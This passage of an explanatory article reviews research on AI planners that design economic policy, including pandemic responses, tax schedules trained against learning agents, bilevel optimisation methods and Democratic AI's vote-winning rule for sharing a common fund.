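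This result does not show that the real payments were wasteful, because the model contains no poverty or hunger and treats everyone within a state alike. The low spending also depends on the weight the federal planner gives to health relative to the economy. When Trott and colleagues multiplied that weight by four, the planner spent $4.4 trillion, more than 100 times as much.

The comparison also favours the trained system. It was trained in the same simulation that scored it, while the real governments were not trying to maximise this score. Trott and colleagues acknowledge that it also had the benefit of hindsight, because its decisions were applied from March 2020 but it was trained in a model fitted to data from the whole of that year. A real government in March 2020 did not know how fast the disease would spread under each level of restrictions.

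To see whether errors in the model would overturn the result, Trott and colleagues varied how strongly unemployment and transmission respond to restrictions. The trained system kept its lead in most cases but lost it when both responses were much stronger. This tests only errors in the size of an effect. The model also assumes that infections never cross state lines and that people comply with a tenth month of restrictions as readily as with the first. The researchers list both assumptions among its limits. They add that the link between restrictions and outcomes might not be causal, and that no data exist on what would have happened under other decisions.

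The study improves on the tax experiments in one respect, because its decision rules are simple weighted sums and a reader can see what drives them. Restrictions tighten as infections rise and loosen as people recover or get vaccinated. The weights also revealed a flaw. The system had learned to relax restrictions partly because time had passed, and Trott and colleagues suggest that a practitioner might remove this dependence on time.

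### Is "proof of concept" a good defence?

The researchers never proposed using any of these rules. Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they did not endorse the tax schedule for the real economy, and in a 2021 version of the paper they called their results a first step that was not ready for use. Trott and colleagues described the pandemic study as a proof of concept and did not endorse its decisions either.

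This is a fair answer to the complaint that a simulation of four workers collecting wood is too simple to represent a country, but it doesn't answer Gasztowtt and colleagues' objection that simpler methods do as well inside the simulations. A proof of concept should show that the method adds something, and the best evidence of that so far is the AI Economist's lead over the Saez formula in Gather-Trade-Build.

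Brookings also accepted the work as a compelling proof of concept, but found the simulated workers more promising than the planner. The models that US analysts use to assess tax proposals calculate what each person in a large set of anonymised tax returns would owe. These models contain thousands of adjustable details but few ways for people to change their behaviour, so they become less reliable as a reform gets larger. Simulated workers that learn their own responses to a reform could help fill that gap, if someone built a realistic enough economy for them to learn in.

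### Larger simulators and newer planners

Later researchers have tended to use Gather-Trade-Build to test new planners, without repeating the original comparison with the Saez formula. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), for example, reports a planner that scored higher on equality multiplied by productivity than the rival methods. One rival raised equality but reduced productivity so much that its score fell.

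Mi, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *EconGym* that rules learned in a world of wood and stone transfer poorly to other settings. Their simulator holds up to 10,000 agents, compared with ten in the AI Economist, and includes firms, banks, pension authorities and central banks as well as households. Users can combine these to study about 25 questions, such as how a later retirement age affects the economy. Mi and colleagues found that in complex settings the best results came from AI agents guided by classical economic methods, whereas one attraction of the AI Economist was that it was supposed to need no economic theory.

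Modelling a single government is another simplification, because real governments compete. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game*, trained several governments at once, each with its own households. In their model, capital moves towards governments with lower taxes. If a government sets its capital tax 10 percentage points above the average, it loses a share φ × 0.10 of its capital in each period, where φ measures how easily capital moves. The researchers raised φ gradually during training, much as Zheng and colleagues had raised the ceiling on tax rates. With two governments, their method produced 4.1% more output and Gini coefficients about 5% lower than a standard reinforcement learning method. This is evidence of a better training method, but it doesn't show whether either method finds better taxes than an economist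 would.

Leads of this size can also be hard to tell from luck. Every training run starts from a random seed, a number that fixes its random choices. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured how much the seed matters in TaxAI, a tax simulator that Mi and colleagues list as calibrated to real data. Sharma simulated 100 households and trained planners with and without the option of paying everyone a basic income, using the same 22 seeds for each version.

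When the planner's goal combined output and equality, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient for wealth by 0.039 on average. Treating the 44 runs as unrelated, as researchers usually do, gave a 95% confidence interval from −0.097 to +0.018, so the effect could have been zero. Sharma then compared the two versions seed by seed. Runs with the same seed tended to have similar results, so this comparison removed much of the random variation and narrowed the interval to between −0.052 and −0.027.

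Luck may have mattered so much in the same experiment because training appeared to settle into one of a few quite different tax systems, depending on the seed. Adding a basic income typically changed average output by only about 6% of the variation between seeds. Gather-Trade-Build seems less sensitive to the seed, since repeated runs usually ended with similar tax schedules, but researchers can't assume that a larger simulator will be as consistent.

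## How can a planner be trained when its subjects keep learning?

The AI Economist's staged training worked in practice, but it doesn't guarantee that the planner finds the best rule for workers who have fully adjusted to it. Researchers have since developed training methods that deal with the agents' adjustment directly, some with proofs.

### The two-level problem

In the two-worker economy, each worker's best response depended only on the tax. Agents usually respond to one another as well, so the planner has to predict the outcome of a whole game. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call this a Stackelberg-Markov game. It has four stages:

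1. The planner commits to a rule r, such as a tax schedule.
2. The rule determines a game for the agents. At each step they observe part of the economy, act and receive rewards. What happens next depends on the current state of the economy and on their actions.
3. Each agent settles on the strategy that earns it the most, given what the others do. When nobody can gain by switching alone, the agents are in a Nash equilibrium.
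4. The planner receives the score W(r, b), where b stands for the strategies of all the agents in that equilibrium.

The planner must find the rule r with the highest W(r, b(r)). Since training is never exact, Zhang and colleagues let each agent fall short of its best response by a small amount δ, and the planner fall short of its best score by ε.

A rule can also lead to more than one equilibrium. Suppose a tax office can carry out only a fixed number of audits. If few people cheat, an audit will probably catch each of them, so cheaters lose money on average. If many people cheat, each is unlikely to be caught, and cheating becomes profitable. Suppose the honest equilibrium is worth 10 to the planner and the dishonest one 2, while a simpler tax has a single equilibrium worth 6.

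Which tax is better depends on how the planner treats this uncertainty. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) distinguishes two approaches. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the agents choose whichever of their best responses is best for the planner, so the planner would expect 10 from the first tax and pick it. In a weak one, they choose whichever is worst for the planner, so the planner would expect 2 from the first tax and pick the simpler one. *Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2022) instead specifies a process, called an oracle, that selects the equilibrium. If the oracle produced the honest equilibrium 75% of the time, the first tax would be worth 8 on average.

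Wei et al. and Zhang et al. both use the strong version, which turns the problem into a joint search over rules and responses. This version is optimistic for a government, because taxpayers don't choose an equilibrium to benefit the government.

### Why following the slope can fail

Planners often improve a rule in small steps. They estimate the slope of the score, called the gradient when the rule contains several numbers, and adjust the rule in the direction that raises the score. In the two-worker economy, the slope of the poorer worker's utility was 4 − 9t, the sum of a direct effect of 4(1 − t) and an effect of −5t from reduced work. The direct effect is never negative, so a planner that uses only the direct effect will keep raising the tax past the best rate of 4/9.

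The table compares two planners that start with no tax. Each changes the rate by a tenth of the slope it calculates, and the workers adjust fully after every step.

| Step | Tax if the planner ignores the response | Poorer worker's utility | Tax if the planner includes it | Poorer worker's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 40% | 1.38 | 40% | 1.38 |
| 2 | 64% | 1.22 | 44% | 1.39 |
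| 3 | 78% | 0.87 | 44% | 1.39 |
| 5 | 92% | 0.36 | 44% | 1.39 |

After five steps, the planner that ignores the workers' response leaves the poorer worker worse off than with no tax. Letting the workers adjust between steps doesn't help, because the planner still calculates each change as if their behaviour will stay the same.

*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) gives a similar example in a game with three positions. The leader earns a point whenever the follower moves from the first position to the second, and the follower earns a point by going on to the third. The leader can force the follower back to the first position, in which case the follower loses a point and the leader has a chance to earn another. But if the leader keeps doing this, the follower learns to skip the second position and the leader earns nothing.

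The correct slope, which researchers call the hypergradient, has two parts:

dW/dr = ∂W/∂r + ∂W/∂b × db/dr.

The first part is the direct effect, and the second multiplies the effect of the agents' behaviour on the score by the change in behaviour that the rule causes. That change, db/dr, is hard to obtain because it depends on the agents' goals, which the planner may not know. *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the hypergradient for a leader and one follower who act repeatedly. The derivation uses the "benefit" of each response, which is how much more the leader can expect to earn after it than after the follower's average response in the same situation.

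### Updating the planner more slowly

The simplest way to account for the workers' response is to let them adjust to each tax before measuring the result. Suppose the planner in the two-worker economy tries a tax of 40%, lets the workers adjust, and then does the same at 42%. The poorer worker's utility rises from 1.3800 to 1.3862. Dividing the gain by 0.02 gives a slope of 0.31, which matches the value of 4 − 9t at 41%. The planner doesn't need to know anything about the workers, but each comparison takes another round of training for them. A schedule with seven brackets would need eight rounds for a single step, one for the current schedule and one for a change in each bracket.

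Two-timescale methods save time by letting both sides learn continuously, with the planner taking smaller steps. For example, the agents' step size in round k might be 1/k^0.6 and the planner's 1/k. By round 1,000, the planner's steps are about 16 times smaller than the agents', so the rule changes slowly enough that the agents can nearly keep up with it. Garrido-Merchán stresses that the choice of speeds can change the solution. The players are in a leader-follower game if one converges before each update by the other, but in a simultaneous-move game if both update at the same rate.

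A slow planner can still move in the wrong direction, as the table showed. *Learning in Stackelberg Mean Field Games* (Zeng, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proves that a slow planner can succeed using only the direct effect if the direct and full slopes point in broadly the same direction, a condition called gradient alignment. The model has one leader and an infinitely large population of identical followers, so the leader only has to track the population's distribution. After k steps, the remaining squared slope is roughly proportional to 1/√k, so taking a hundred times as many steps makes it about ten times smaller.

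In the two-worker economy the condition fails, because the direct and full slopes have opposite signs at every tax rate between 44% and 100%. Even at the best rate, the direct slope is about 2.2. So the proof doesn't cover one of the simplest redistributive taxes. But the method did well in simulations of market entry and shop location, with 30 runs for each setting. In a third simulation, of firms managing their stocks, it came close to a standard method that trains leader and followers together.

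*Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (2024) also uses a slow planner but gives it a better signal. Each agent's payment moves gradually towards that agent's externality, the cost its action imposes on others. On a busy road, for instance, a trip that delays other drivers by five minutes in total would carry a toll worth five minutes of their time. When the payments stop changing, the agents' selfish choices also minimise the total cost to society. The paper gives conditions under which the process converges and tests it on games including route choice. The planner must be able to calculate the externalities, and the total cost must depend only on what the agents do.

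### Differentiating through the agents' learning

If the agents are computer programs, the planner can calculate how a change in incentives would alter what they learn. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called MetaGrad:

1. The agents play under the current incentives.
2. Each agent takes one learning step, which changes the weights of its network.
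3. The agents play again with the new weights, and the planner records its score.
4. The planner calculates how the score depends on each agent's new weights and how those weights depended on the incentives. It multiplies the two and adds up the results for all the agents.
5. The planner changes the incentives in the direction this sum indicates. The second batch of play also serves as the agents' experience for the next round.

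Yang and colleagues tested MetaGrad in Escape Room, the game in which some agents must pull a lever so that others can leave. An agent earns 10 points for leaving and loses 1 for pulling the lever. The planner can give up to 2 points for an action, and its score is the agents' total reward from the game minus the points it gives. With five agents, two of them on the lever, the best score is just under 26, because the three who leave earn 30, the two on the lever lose 2, and the planner must give slightly more than 2. MetaGrad scored about 26, and with ten agents it reached the best score of about 40.

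A planner trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, the researchers' equivalent of the AI Economist, succeeded in only one of eight runs. That run used the same random seed as their search for good settings. Ordinary reinforcement learning measures a payment's effect within the game where the planner makes it, but agents change their behaviour only after learning from that game.

MetaGrad also set taxes in a smaller version of Gather-Trade-Build. It scored higher on productivity times equality than the ordinary planner, though with only four runs for each method. In one training run, heavy taxes on the skilled workers had made incomes almost equal after 1,300 games, which gave the planner a high score. But the workers then earned less, and output reached its lowest point around game 8,900. The planner changed its taxes, and output recovered by game 100,000.

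MetaGrad looks only one learning step ahead, which may explain this early mistake. Suppose the workers in the two-worker economy close a tenth of the gap between their current labour and their best response in each learning step. A planner that looks one step ahead accounts for only a tenth of the lost rebate. The slope it follows is 4(1 − t) − 0.5t, so it settles on a tax of 89%. Looking ten steps ahead would capture 65% of the response and bring the tax down to 55%. Looking only one step ahead matters less in Escape Room, because a small payment there opens a door worth 30 points.

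A longer lookahead requires the computer to differentiate through every extra learning step, which Gasztowtt and colleagues report takes considerable computing power and memory. In their comparison, all three bandit methods beat MetaGrad in Harvest, Clean Up and a version of Escape Room. The methods were not tested on identical terms, because the researchers gave agents a fixed number of games to adjust before scoring each rule but made an exception for MetaGrad due to its computing demands.

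MetaGrad also needs access to the agents' weights and learning steps, which is impossible when the agents are people. Yang and colleagues suggest using networks trained to imitate the agents instead. Zheng, King and Lu (2026) say in *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games* that MetaGrad has no proof of convergence.

### Training the agents in advance

Gerstgrasser and Parkes avoid retraining the agents for each new rule by preparing them beforehand:

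1. The agents play under many randomly chosen rules. They receive a description of each rule, so a single network can learn how to respond to all of them.
2. The planner then trains against these agents. At the start of each game they learn what the rule is, and they respond to it immediately.

For a tax schedule, the description could be the list of rates. A leader that reacts to events must instead answer questions about how it will act. One test game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The leader says how it will act in the first round, after the other player cooperates, and after the other player betrays it.

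These questions also solve a problem that arises even when agents respond perfectly straight away. Gerstgrasser and Parkes proved that standard reinforcement learning can fail in that case. In the prisoner's dilemma, a leader does well by threatening to punish defection. But if the threat works, the follower always cooperates, so the leader never gets experience showing that the threat is useful. Similarly, a fine that deters all fraud raises no money, so a planner that learned only from fines it had collected might drop it.

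The solution is to make the questions part of the game that the leader learns from, so that it answers the question about punishment shortly before it receives the reward that the answer produces. The leader must also act in the game as it answered. In one test, learning failed when the leader could observe a step counter, because it could then act differently during the questions and the game itself.

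Gerstgrasser and Parkes tried their method on 12 repeated games for two players. It came close to the best possible score in about 50,000 steps, including the agents' advance training. An evolutionary method from Balaguer and colleagues reached similar scores after 1.28 billion steps. The gap may be smaller, because 1.28 billion is the length of the full run and Balaguer and colleagues did not publish intermediate scores.

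If the agents give their best responses and the planner finds the best rule given those responses, the result is a leader-follower equilibrium. Gerstgrasser and Parkes say the AI Economist lacks this guarantee, because its workers did not train to convergence and its planner seems to have collected rewards while they were still learning. They describe its staged training as a rudimentary form of their own method. Training agents in advance is harder for a full tax schedule than for the prisoner's dilemma, because the agents can't practise under all 1.8 billion schedules and would have to respond well to many they had never seen.

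### Doing without the slope of the response

Some methods never calculate how the agents' behaviour changes with the rule. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Incentive Design without Hypergradients*, use only the slope of the cost to society, which they call the social gradient. Each agent pays a charge on its action, and the planner updates the charges by

new charge = old charge + step size × social gradient.

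For example, suppose a factory would emit 3 tonnes without a charge and cuts emissions by a tonne for each unit of the charge. The best level for society is 1 tonne, and the harm from an extra tonne equals the number of tonnes above that level. With a step size of 0.5, the charge rises from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, while emissions fall from 3 to 2, 1.5 and 1.25, eventually settling at a charge of 2 and emissions of 1 tonne. The planner doesn't have to know how strongly the factory responds, only that a higher charge reduces emissions.

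Vasileiou and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this works for several agents who affect one another, even if the planner updates the charges before the agents have finished adjusting. The planner must adjust more slowly than the agents and know a safe range of charges that contains the best ones. In a test with five players and two learning rules, the method converged from 100 random starting points. In a second experiment with different speeds, the agents' unfinished adjustment distorted the planner's updates when its speed was too close to theirs, and progress was poor when it was much slower.

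Zheng, King and Lu use a penalty instead. Their method, PANDA, searches over the rule and the agents' strategies together, and minimises

planner's cost + λ × equilibrium gap.

The gap measures how much the players could gain in total by each switching to a better strategy, so it is zero in equilibrium. The constant λ sets how heavily the gap counts. In one test with λ at 1, the planner did well but the players were far from equilibrium, so they would not actually have kept to those strategies. With λ at 4 or 10, the gap was close to zero, though the planner scored slightly lower at 10. PANDA needs a number of samples roughly proportional to 1/ε³, where ε is the allowed error, so halving the error takes about eight times as many samples.

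Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, score the planner on whatever strategy a fixed learning program produces, even if better responses exist. During training, they replace each reward with a random one that has the same average. For example, an agent due 3 coins might instead get a 30% chance of 10 coins and otherwise nothing. The planner's choices then affect the agent's learning only through probabilities that the planner knows, so it can estimate how changing those choices would change its score without looking inside the learning program. This works even if there are several best responses. However, the planner's rule is tuned to one learning program, and halving the error in the agent's learning takes about 64 times as many samples.

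### What the proofs assume

Several of these proofs are recent, and each covers only a limited kind of economy:

| Method | Assumption | How a real economy could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow planner using the direct effect | The agents are identical | People differ in skill, wealth and ability to avoid tax |
| Social gradient | Society's cost depends only on what agents do | Taxes also move money from one person to another |
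| Social gradient | Each agent can face a separate charge | Tax laws usually apply one schedule to many people |
| PANDA | There are two players, and one's gain is the other's loss | Trade can benefit both sides |
| Side payments to independent agents | No agent's action affects another agent | A tax on builders can reduce what gatherers earn |

The last row refers to Wei and colleagues, whose planner pays each agent to behave in ways that serve the planner's goal. Their proof allows an agent to have several best responses, but it avoids the hardest part of the problem by assuming that agents don't interact. That assumption fails in Gather-Trade-Build, where workers buy from one another and compete for wood.

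The first three methods in the table also need a single equilibrium for each rule, which the tax office with limited audits doesn't have. Zeng and colleagues, like Zheng, King and Lu, ensure this by rewarding agents for acting somewhat randomly, much as the AI Economist's planner was rewarded early in training. A large enough bonus leaves only one equilibrium, but it also changes the game. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their method therefore doesn't find the equilibrium of the original game.

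Another common requirement is that people's responses change smoothly as the rule changes. Saxena and Aggarwal point out that the best response can jump when the rule changes slightly, and the usual slope calculations then no longer apply. For instance, a small tax rise might lead someone to retire or close a business rather than work a few minutes less.

Even when the assumptions hold, the proofs for PANDA, the slow planner and side payments guarantee only a stationary point, where the slope is zero. That point may be a minor peak, with a much better rule elsewhere. Vasileiou and colleagues can guarantee the best charges because they assume that society's cost has a single lowest point and rises steadily away from it. The proofs for PANDA and the slow planner also apply to strategies written as a table with a separate entry for each situation, whereas large simulations use neural networks.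 Rawat notes that reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to find the best solution without such tables.

*Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2026) describes earlier guarantees for leader-follower learning as mostly local or dependent on strong assumptions, such as short-sighted followers. It bounds the error after a finite number of steps in games where one player's gain need not be the other's loss, but only for one leader and one follower.

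Methods with a slow planner also require people to adjust faster than the rules change. A simulation can run as long as necessary, but a government may change its taxes every few years, even though a tax that affects education or retirement saving can take decades to have its full effect.

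## Can an AI design a way of sharing money that people vote for?

The planners described so far trained on simulated agents that pursued a reward, and researchers chose the formula that scored the outcome. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, instead trained a planner on neural networks that imitate real people, and scored it by how many of them would vote for its rule. The planner had to divide a common fund among the four players who had paid into it. When new players tried the resulting rule for real money, it won more votes than three well-known ways of sharing. But its lead over the strongest of them was small, and disappeared when wealth was most unequal.

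### The game

Four people play together online. In every round one player gets 10 coins and the other three get 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins each. The computer picks the 10-coin player at random, and everyone's allowance stays the same for the whole session. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The game multiplies the fund by 1.6, and a rule divides it among the players. A player with e coins who gives c and gets a payout of y from the fund therefore earns

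e − c + y.

The group earns the most if everyone gives all their coins, because each coin in the fund becomes 1.6 coins. Whether an individual also earns more by giving depends on the rule for sharing the fund.

Each group played 34 rounds. In the first ten, players received equal shares of the fund. A "referee A" decided the shares in the next ten, and a "referee B" decided them in the ten after that. One referee used the AI's rule and the other used a rival rule, in varying order. Players had to work out from their payouts how each referee divided the fund. They then voted for the one they wanted for four more paid rounds. The chance of getting a referee equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference. A session took 20 to 30 minutes and paid up to £8.

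### Three ways to share the fund

Koster and colleagues took the rival rules from political philosophy:

- **Strict egalitarian:** everyone gets a quarter of the fund, whatever they gave.
- **Libertarian:** everyone gets back 1.6 times what they gave. Koster and colleagues cite the philosopher Robert Nozick for this principle.
- **Liberal egalitarian:** payouts are proportional to the fraction of their coins that people gave, so giving 2 coins out of 2 counts for twice as much as giving 5 out of 10. The idea, for which they cite Ronald Dworkin, is that people should answer for their choices but not for the advantages they started with.

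Suppose four players have 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins and give 5, 2, 2 and 2. The fund holds 11 coins, which become 17.6. The liberal egalitarian rule shares the fund in proportion to the fraction of their coins each player gave. These fractions are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 3.5, so the rich player gets 0.5/3.5, or a seventh of the fund.

| Rule | Rich player's payout | Rich player's earnings, with the 5 coins kept | Each poorer player's payout and earnings |
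|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |

The poorer players do best under the liberal egalitarian rule in this round, but the rich player would have earned more by keeping all 10 coins. If the poorer players give everything and the rich player gives x, the rich player's payout is

1.6 × (x + 6) × x / (x + 30).

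A rich player who gives 0, 5 or 10 coins gets back 0, 2.5 or 6.4, and ends up with 10, 7.5 or 6.4 in total. A rich player who cares only about money will therefore stop giving. The poorer players then share a fund of 9.6 coins, or 3.2 each, which is what the libertarian rule would have paid them.

The problem is less severe when wealth is more equal. If the poorer players start with t coins each and everyone contributes everything, each player's payout is 4 + 1.2t. This exceeds the rich player's starting 10 coins only if t is above 5. So under full cooperation the rich player loses coins when the others start with 2 or 4 each, and gains when they start with 6 or more.

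The other rules also have weaknesses. Under strict equality, players get back only 0.4 coins for each coin they give, so everyone is tempted to free ride, giving nothing and living off the others. Under the libertarian rule, they get back 1.6 coins for each coin they give, which removes the temptation but leaves the rich player with five times as much as the others.

Real players behaved roughly as this arithmetic predicts. In the first experiment, with 756 people, contributions fell over the ten rounds under strict equality and rose under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players soon learned to give more, while the rich player's contributions stayed flat. Rich players also gave less under this rule when the other players had less.

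### Training on copies of people

A planner needs far more games than people can play, so Koster and colleagues built simulated players from records of human play. They worked in a cycle:

1. **Collect human play.** The first training data came from about 4,000 records of people playing under various rules and allowances.
2. **Train behavioural clones.** A behavioural clone is a neural network trained to imitate how people acted. After each round, the clone takes in what all four players had, gave and received. It then gives a probability for each number of coins that its player might contribute next. It has a memory, so it can reproduce a person who gives less after several bad rounds. The researchers checked the clones against 384 new people.
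3. **Let the clones vote.** A formula turns each clone's payouts under two rules into a probability of voting for one of them.
4. **Optimise the rule.** The planner adjusts its way of dividing the fund to win more of these votes.
5. **Test the rule on new people.** Their play and votes then go into the data for another cycle.

In step 3, write R for a player's total payouts over ten rounds, divided by the player's allowance per round. A clone votes for rule A over rule B with probability

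1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × (R under A − R under B))).

The researchers chose R because it was the best predictor of votes in their pilot games. Suppose rule A pays a player 2 coins more than rule B over the whole game. For a player with 2 coins a round, this raises R by 1, and the probability of a vote for A is about 80%. For a player with 10 coins a round, it raises R by 0.2, and the probability is only 57%. It therefore takes far fewer coins to win a poorer player's vote than the rich player's, and there are three times as many poorer players.

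The formula also leaves out the coins that players keep. In the example above, a rich player who gave all 10 coins earned 6.4, and one who gave nothing earned 10, but the first player has the higher R. The formula therefore overstates how much rich players like a rule that gets them to give.

For step 4, the planner's network takes in each player's allowance, contribution and fraction of the allowance given in the current round, and produces four shares that add up to 1. In each of 10,000 updates, clones played 512 games under the planner's rule and 512 under a fixed opponent, then cast 2,048 votes. The researchers chose the liberal egalitarian rule as the opponent because it won a tournament in which clones voted between many mixtures of the three philosophical rules.

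This arrangement avoids much of the difficulty of training a planner while its subjects learn. The clones' networks stay fixed, so a clone adjusts to a new rule only within a ten-round game, as people do. Training the planner on whole games and the votes at the end can therefore account for this adjustment.

The clones learned from people who had played under other rules, so they may be unreliable when a new rule puts players in situations that nobody in the data faced. Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom worked on Democratic AI, call this a general paradox, because designers need a good model of people to find a good rule but need the rule to collect the data for the model.

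Repeating the cycle helps because each round of data comes from people playing under something closer to the final rule. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) dropped the hand-picked opponent. Groups played twice under the same rule and voted for the game they preferred, so the planner learned from chance differences between the two games. After seven cycles and 1,656 participants, the planner had a rule that new players preferred to a strong rival.

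### The rule it found

The Democratic AI planner uses a variant of the liberal egalitarian rule. It pays people according to the fraction of their coins they give, but returns almost nothing to anyone who gives less than about half.

The equal version of the game shows what such a cut-off does. Suppose all four players have 10 coins, three of them give everything, and the fourth gives 4. The fund is worth 54.4. Under the libertarian rule, the fourth player gets 6.4 back and ends with 12.4, compared with 16 for giving everything. Now suppose the rule pays nothing to people who give less than half and splits the fund among the rest. The fourth player ends with 6, and each of the others gets 18.1. Giving everything is now worth 10 coins more to the fourth player, where before it was worth 3.6. (The real rule is smoother than this, and its exact payouts differ.)

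Strong incentives matter because players have only ten rounds to discover how the referee behaves. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that the planner over-rewarded giving in the equal game so that people would learn sooner that giving was profitable.

The researchers deliberately gave the planner no memory, so its rule depends only on the current round, and a player's earlier rounds can't count against them. This also let the researchers draw the whole rule as a coloured chart, with the rich player's fraction on one axis and the poorer players' average on the other. In a survey after the vote, players rated the AI's rule as more transparent and predictable than strict equality. No rule is easier to predict than equal shares, so I suspect players rated the AI's rule highly partly because they liked it.

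None of the rival rules in the tournament had a cut-off. They all paid out in proportion to some mixture of contributions, so none could punish free riders as sharply as the AI's rule. A person could easily have written "liberal egalitarian, but nothing for those who give less than half", and the experiments don't show whether the AI's version would have beaten it. As with the AI Economist, some of the planner's lead may come from the limits of the rules it faced.

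### How people voted

In all, 4,776 people took part in the first three experiments, compared with 115 in the AI Economist's trial. These are the votes for the AI's rule against each rival:

| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on "rational" agents | 421 of 736 | 57.2% |
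| Trained human referees | 138 of 219 | 63.0% |

The figure for the human referees is 62.4% in the text of the published paper and 63.3% in an earlier preprint. The counts here come from the published chart. All five leads were statistically significant. The test for the rival rules took into account that four people who have shared a game tend to vote alike.

The AI's rule beat strict equality and the libertarian rule at every level of inequality. In the unequal games, 77% of the poorer players voted for it over the libertarian rule, but only 22% of the rich players did. It still won a majority because the poorer players outnumbered the rich ones.

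The liberal egalitarian rule was a much harder opponent. The next table sets the votes of real people, from the chart in Koster and colleagues, beside the votes that the clones cast in simulation:

| Coins per round | Clones for the AI's rule | People for the AI's rule | Poorer players | Rich players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 51.3% | 46.0% | 41% | 61% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 51.0% | 51.8% | 49% | 60% |
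| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 51.6% | 58.2% | 57% | 63% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 51.5% | 51.7% | 56% | 40% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 51.9% | 64.5% | – | – |

For the two most unequal versions together, Koster and colleagues report that the AI's rule won 47.4% of the vote, though the counts in their chart give 48.8%. Either way, it had no lead. They tested only whether it was ahead, so the test can't show whether it was behind. In the most unequal version, about three in five of the poorer players preferred the liberal egalitarian rule.

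The cut-off probably helps little in these games. If the poorer players have only 2 or 4 coins, a rich player under the liberal egalitarian rule does best by giving nothing. That player already receives nothing from the fund, so threatening to withhold the payout has no effect.

The AI's rule did best when everyone had the same allowance. The libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules are then identical, because people who give the same fraction of their allowance also give the same number of coins. The experiment therefore ran the same comparison twice, with different people. The AI's rule won 62% of the votes the first time and 65% the second, so this result is fairly solid.

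The clones did not predict this result. They gave the AI's rule about 52% of their votes in the equal game, and a similarly narrow win at every other level of inequality. The planner therefore correctly predicted an overall win over the liberal egalitarian rule, but not which levels of inequality the win would come from.

One explanation is that people care about more than their own payouts. In the preprint's supplement, Koster and colleagues found that payouts and contributions did not fully explain the votes against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules. In their survey, the best predictor of a vote was which referee the player thought would be better for them personally. But opinions about which referee was fairer and which encouraged people to work together also predicted votes, and the clones' voting formula includes neither opinion.

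### Did the planner need human data?

Training simulated players to imitate people is expensive because it requires human data. If people simply learn to earn as much as they can, researchers could program simulated players to do that instead. To test this, Koster and colleagues trained a second planner on such "rational" players and let people choose between the two planners' rules.

Each rational player knew the rule exactly and started with a random level of generosity. After every round, it changed its contribution in the direction that would have raised its earnings, assuming the others kept giving the same amount. The rational players voted by the same formula as the clones, so the second planner still relied on human data for its votes. Any difference between the two rules should come from how the simulated players contributed.

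In the unequal games, the second planner paid nearly everything to the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes. But rich human players quickly stopped giving, which left everyone with less to share. Overall, 57.2% of people preferred the rule trained on clones. Koster and colleagues conclude that human data may be crucial for this kind of design.

But the lead varied with the level of inequality. When the poorer players had 6 or 8 coins, the rule trained on clones won 66% of the votes. When they had 2 or 4 coins, it won 53%, and the poorer players were almost evenly split. In the equal game it won 48%, effectively a tie. So the evidence for using human data comes mostly from moderately unequal games, even though the rational planner's strategy of neglecting the rich player seems most harmful when that player holds most of the money.

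The comparison also tests only one idea of rationality. These players consider only the current round, so they would never give coins now to keep others giving later. They also know the rule from the start, while real people have to discover it. A better model of how people learn might have closed the gap without cloning. Tacchetti and colleagues mention a later planner, trained on simulated players that learned for themselves, whose rule did carry over to people in a similar game.

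I therefore read the result as evidence that a planner needs a realistic model of how people respond. Copying human play is one way to get such a model, and in this game it worked better than a simple textbook alternative.

### Against human referees

The last experiment tested whether people could do the planner's job. Koster and colleagues recruited 61 former players and trained them for up to an hour. The trainees passed a quiz on the game, then divided the fund among clones in three practice games and saw how many votes they had won after each one. They then refereed real groups with allowances of 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, and earned £2 for every vote.

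The AI's rule won about 63% of the votes, with 69% of the poorer players and 45% of the rich ones choosing it. The human referees responded less than the AI's rule did to what players contributed. They were more reluctant to leave the rich player with a low payout, and they gave too little to poorer players who contributed most of what they had.

The researchers added delays copied from human referees to the AI's decisions, because players might otherwise have preferred the AI for its speed. Unlike the AI, the human referees could remember earlier rounds.

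But the planner had far more practice than the human referees, with about 5 million simulated games under its own rule. The referees also had to decide afresh in every round, under time pressure, instead of working out a rule in advance. People who set economic rules in real life can study data, consult others and revise a draft, so they would be much harder to beat than the briefly trained amateurs the planner beat in this experiment.

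### What the game leaves out

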